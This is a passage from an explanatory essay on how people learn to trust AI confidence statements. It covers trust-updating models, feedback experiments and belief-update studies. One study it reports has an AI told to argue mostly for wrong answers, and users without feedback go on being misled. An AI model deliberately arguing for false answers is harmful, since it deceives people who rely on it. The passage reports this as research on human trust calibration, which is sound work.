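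log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

The intercept b measures baseline trust. When the AI states 50%, the last term is zero, so b alone determines how far the participant trusts it. The slope w measures sensitivity to confidence, or how much the participant's opinion changes when the AI's figure does. A participant with b = 0 and w = 1 copies the AI. If w is 0, she ignores the AI's confidence, and if w is negative, she trusts the AI less when it is more confident. Bridgewater's correction for its AI forecaster has the same form, with b = 0 and w = 1.73.

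Li and Steyvers estimated that participants began with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. A person with these values who sees "50%" gives the AI a 65% chance of being right. If she sees "80%", the odds are 4 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the right-hand side is 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39, or about 1.56, which corresponds to a probability of 83%.

After each round, the participant adjusts both numbers according to how wrong she was. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, her error is g − v, and the learning rule is

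new b = b + αᵦ × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c/(1 − c))

The two α's are learning rates, and each can differ between rounds when the AI was right and rounds when it was wrong. Psychologists call this kind of update a Rescorla–Wagner rule, after a theory of how animals learn from rewards.

If the person at 83% learns that the AI was wrong, her error is −0.83. With the overconfident AI, the average learning rates after a mistake were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls from 0.60 to 0.22 and w from 0.69 to 0.63. The next time she sees "80%", she gives the AI a 75% chance of being right, eight percentage points lower than before, almost entirely because b fell. When the overconfident AI was right, participants mainly adjusted w, with a learning rate of 0.55. Li and Steyvers suggest that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about how an AI is miscalibrated.

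After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, participants' average b was −1.9 and their average w was about 2.8. The AI's real pattern has the same mathematical form, with a b of −8 and a w of 8, so participants had moved both numbers in the right direction but not far enough. When the AI stated 70%, a person with the average b and w would put its chance of being right at 62%, but the true figure was 26%.

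In the model, people who learned to use the reversed AI ended with an average w of −2.15, meaning that they treated high confidence as a bad sign. Those who failed ended at 0.01, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't learned that it was a bad one. When the AI was wrong, the learners adjusted w more than 30 times as fast as those who failed.

Li and Steyvers' model correctly predicted 75% of participants' judgments, so a simple rule can reproduce much of what people did, though other rules might do so as well. The model uses fixed learning rates, so the fiftieth surprise moves the estimate as much as an equally large one in the first round. In Bayesian updating with a Beta distribution, each new report moves the estimate less than the one before because the record is longer. Fixed rates make a person's estimate less stable than it should be when the AI stays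 the same, but they would help her notice if the company replaced the model.

### From coloured dots to a chatbot

The dots experiment made learning easier than ordinary use of a chatbot does, partly because the AI's confidence was such a strong signal. It could raise a participant's accuracy from 50% to 97%. In Sánchez's tests of Claude Fable 5 on documents, 205 of the 241 answers with a stated confidence were right, so a user who accepted them all would judge 85% of them correctly. Knowing the whole reliability curve would raise that only to 86%, by letting her reject the seven answers below 60% confidence. Someone using Fable 5 for this work therefore has little to gain from learning the curve unless mistakes would be serious, and the pattern would be much harder to see than in the dots experiment.

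Mistakes are also rarer in ordinary use. The experimental AI was wrong in about 25 of its 50 rounds, while an AI that is right 85% of the time would be wrong in only seven or eight. Users need those mistakes to find out which stated percentages to distrust.

Most importantly, participants learned after every answer whether the AI had been right, but the ferry user may never find out unless she goes to the harbour. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this feedback matters. People answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI before answering again. Depending on the group, the researchers had told the AI to argue mostly for right answers or mostly for wrong ones. The table shows how often the AI persuaded people.

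| | AI with a helpful record | AI with an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| People received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people showed no sign of noticing that an AI had misled them every time. With feedback, their trust usually started high and fell only when the AI proved wrong. Non-reductionists defend roughly this kind of default trust. The experiment shows its weakness for chatbot users, who may never learn that they have a reason to doubt what the AI tells them.

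Experience can raise confidence even without feedback. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip and showed AI advice to some of them, chosen at random. Seeing the advice made people more confident in the AI and in themselves. In a related study, 200 people could choose whether to see advice from which the researchers had removed a key step. Those who took it wrote more detailed plans but didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed important information.

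Participants in the dots experiment also had no useful evidence of their own to combine with the AI's confidence. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied people who did. They showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then said either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. About half of them knew how often the AI gave each recommendation for people over 21 and for people under 21, which let them calculate its likelihood ratio.

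If that likelihood ratio were 3, a person who started at 80% should move to 92% on hearing "over 21". In the experiment, people who started above about 62% hardly moved when the AI agreed with them. They moved furthest when it contradicted an opinion they held very confidently, whereas under Bayes' theorem a fixed likelihood ratio changes a probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. People showed the same pattern whether or not they had information about the AI's accuracy.

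One explanation is that participants treated the recommendation as a claim to agree or disagree with. Someone who is 70% confident that the person in the photograph is over 21 already agrees with the AI's recommendation, so she sees no reason to change her estimate. Kovach and colleagues found that a rule of this kind predicted people's revisions better than a flexible version of Bayes' theorem. People who follow the rule make the same mistake as the doctor who gains no confidence when a colleague independently arrives at the same dose.

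### The belief update gate

Even with feedback, people may be slow to revise their opinion of an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten rounds of each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the trip rounds and 90% of the picture rounds. After each round, participants saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

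The researchers compared each revision with the Bayesian one. They used a Beta distribution and inferred how firm each person's opinion was from what she said she would believe after one right or one wrong answer. Suppose she starts at 70% and gives this opinion the weight of ten earlier answers. She should move to 8/11, or 73%, if the AI is right, and to 7/11, or 64%, if it is wrong. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

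An average like this could mean that every estimate moves halfway, or that some move fully and others not at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. The slope comparing actual changes with Bayesian ones was 0.49 across all estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.95 among the estimates that changed. They call this a "belief update gate", because one has to ask whether an estimate moves at all before asking how far.

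The 0.95 covers only estimates that people changed, so it leaves out the occasions when they should have changed an estimate and didn't. It therefore doesn't show that people are good Bayesians once they start to revise. Biswas and colleagues point out that an unchanged estimate is also ambiguous. A person whose credence rises from 70% to 73% may still report 70% because she thinks in round numbers.

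Rounding alone probably can't account for the result, though. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten will report no change for several rounds and then jump by ten points, which is more than Bayes' theorem requires for that round. Over many rounds, the jumps should roughly make up for the rounds without change, so the average change should be close to the Bayesian one, not half of it. Some people also never changed their estimates during the 30 rounds. Their estimates started roughly 30 percentage points from the AI's true accuracy, about as far as everyone else's, and were still that far off at the end of each task, while the others had reduced their average error to 21 points.

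People also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, because the AI's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in another. But participants didn't know that, and it is reasonable to expect a system that does well at one task to be somewhat better at others. They might then be slow to correct a mistaken expectation, though. If the ferry user trusts her chatbot because it corrects her grammar well, she may at first trust its timetables too much, and may still do so after missing a boat.
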